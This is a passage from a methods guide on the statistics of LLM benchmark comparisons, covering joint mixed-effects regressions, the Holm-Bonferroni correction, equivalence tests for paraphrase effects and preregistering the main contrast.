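Długosz and colleagues fitted a separate regression to each model, which can't test whether two models differ. A joint regression can. For model $m$, problem $i$ and condition $c$, it is

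$$\ln\frac{P(\text{right})_{imc}}{1-P(\text{right})_{imc}} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_c + \theta_{mc} + u_i + v_{im} + w_{ic}$$

One model and one condition, usually the no-material baseline, serve as the reference.

- $\alpha_m$ is how much better or worse model $m$ does at baseline than the reference model.
- $\beta_c$ is the effect of the condition on the reference model.
- $\theta_{mc}$ is the model-by-condition interaction, or how much more the condition affects model $m$ than the reference model. This is the term to test.
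- $u_i$ is the general difficulty of the problem.
- $v_{im}$ is the problem's extra difficulty for one model. It ties together that model's answers to the problem, including repeated runs.
- $w_{ic}$ allows the condition to help more on some problems than on others.

The last three are random effects. In the notation of common statistical software, the regression is `Correct ~ Model * Condition + (1 + Condition | Problem) + (1 | Problem:Model)`.

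To study size and family, the interaction can be split further:

$$\theta_{mc} = b_c\,x_m + \phi_{f(m),c} + r_{mc}$$

Here $x_m$ is the logarithm of the model's size, $b_c$ is the effect of size on the response to the condition, and $\phi_{f(m),c}$ is the shared response of the model's family. The random term $r_{mc}$ is the part of the response specific to one model. Leaving it out is a serious error, because the calculation then doesn't account for how few models there are. Two or three families are too few to show how much families vary in general, so it is best to estimate each family's response as a separate constant.

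These regressions can fail when a model gets everything right in one condition, as GPT-5-mini nearly did at baseline, because the log-odds are then infinite. Bootstrapping the double difference in percentage points still gives an estimate, although the ceiling on accuracy makes the estimate harder to interpret. The bootstrap is a useful check in other cases too, because the regression tests for an interaction in log-odds, which can disappear when the results are measured in percentage points.

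Official guidance now supports this approach. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies mixed regressions of this kind to benchmark results to estimate each item's difficulty and separate the sources of variation in the scores. According to Executive Gov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, the report responds to evaluations that rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different measures of performance or fail to quantify uncertainty. NIST has also drafted voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes analysis and reporting as the last of the draft's three stages.

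### Correcting for many comparisons

Twelve models form 66 pairs, so testing each pair under six conditions means testing 396 differences. If no two models really differed, about 20 of those tests would still be significant at the 5% level.

The Holm-Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of one or more false positives at or below 5%. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With 20 tests, the smallest has to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on. Once a p-value misses its limit, that result and all those after it count as not significant. In the GSM-Symbolic reanalysis, Phi-2's p-value of less than 0.001 is below the first limit of 0.0025, but Phi-3.5-mini's 0.013 is above the second limit of 0.0026. Only one of the eight drops that were significant before the correction therefore remains significant. The correction is valid even when the tests share a baseline, but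 it doesn't remove any bias the baseline introduces.

A strict correction also makes real differences harder to detect, so it is better to make fewer comparisons. A study with one main comparison needs no correction for it. An exploratory study can use a less strict correction, which controls the expected share of false positives among the significant results, and then retest the interesting differences on new problems.

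### Showing that a paraphrase has no effect

Researchers often want to show that a change made no difference, for example that a model responds to a procedure's meaning and not to its wording. A non-significant result isn't enough, because a small study will rarely find anything significant. For an equivalence test, the researchers first choose a margin, the largest change they would regard as unimportant. The test assumes that the true change is at least that large unless the data show otherwise. They can claim equivalence if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin, which amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each limit.

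GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy fell by 1 point with the content swap (p = 0.755), and the 90% interval runs from −4.5 to +2.5 points. With a margin of 5 points, the swap had no important effect on accuracy, but with a margin of 3 points the result is inconclusive despite the very high p-value. Researchers therefore have to fix the margin before anyone sees the data.

Showing equivalence usually takes more problems than researchers expect. If the true change is zero and 10% of answers flip, a test needs about 950 problems to have an 80% chance of confirming that the change is within 3 points of zero. If 30% flip, it needs about 2,850.

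A test of wording should compare the paraphrase with the original procedure rather than with the baseline, because both versions may improve on the baseline. Helpful and harmful changes to answers can also cancel out, leaving the overall score the same. A claim that wording doesn't affect a model's answers therefore needs a second test, which checks whether more answers change between the two wordings than between two runs of the same wording.

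To claim that two models are equally sensitive to wording, researchers should apply the equivalence test to the double difference. Separate tests could find both models within 5 points of zero even if one gained 4 points and the other lost 4.

### Stating the main contrast in advance

With a dozen models, seven conditions, several scales and more than one way to treat missing answers, some combination will almost always produce a striking difference. Researchers can protect themselves by writing down the main comparison before running it. For example:

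> For each model, we will subtract the accuracy with the content swap from the accuracy with the correct procedure. The main result is this difference for the 7B model minus the difference for the 32B model, in percentage points. Missing answers count as wrong. We will run 1,250 problems once in each condition and report a 95% interval from 10,000 bootstrap samples of whole problems.

The number of problems in the main test should be based on a pilot that measures how often each model's answers flip. The main test should exclude the pilot problems, and its size has to stay fixed, because adding problems until the result becomes significant greatly increases the chance of a false positive.

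Researchers can still report anything else they notice, as long as they label it exploratory. If the most interesting difference is between two models that nobody planned to compare, the simplest way to test it is to run both on new problems from the same generator.
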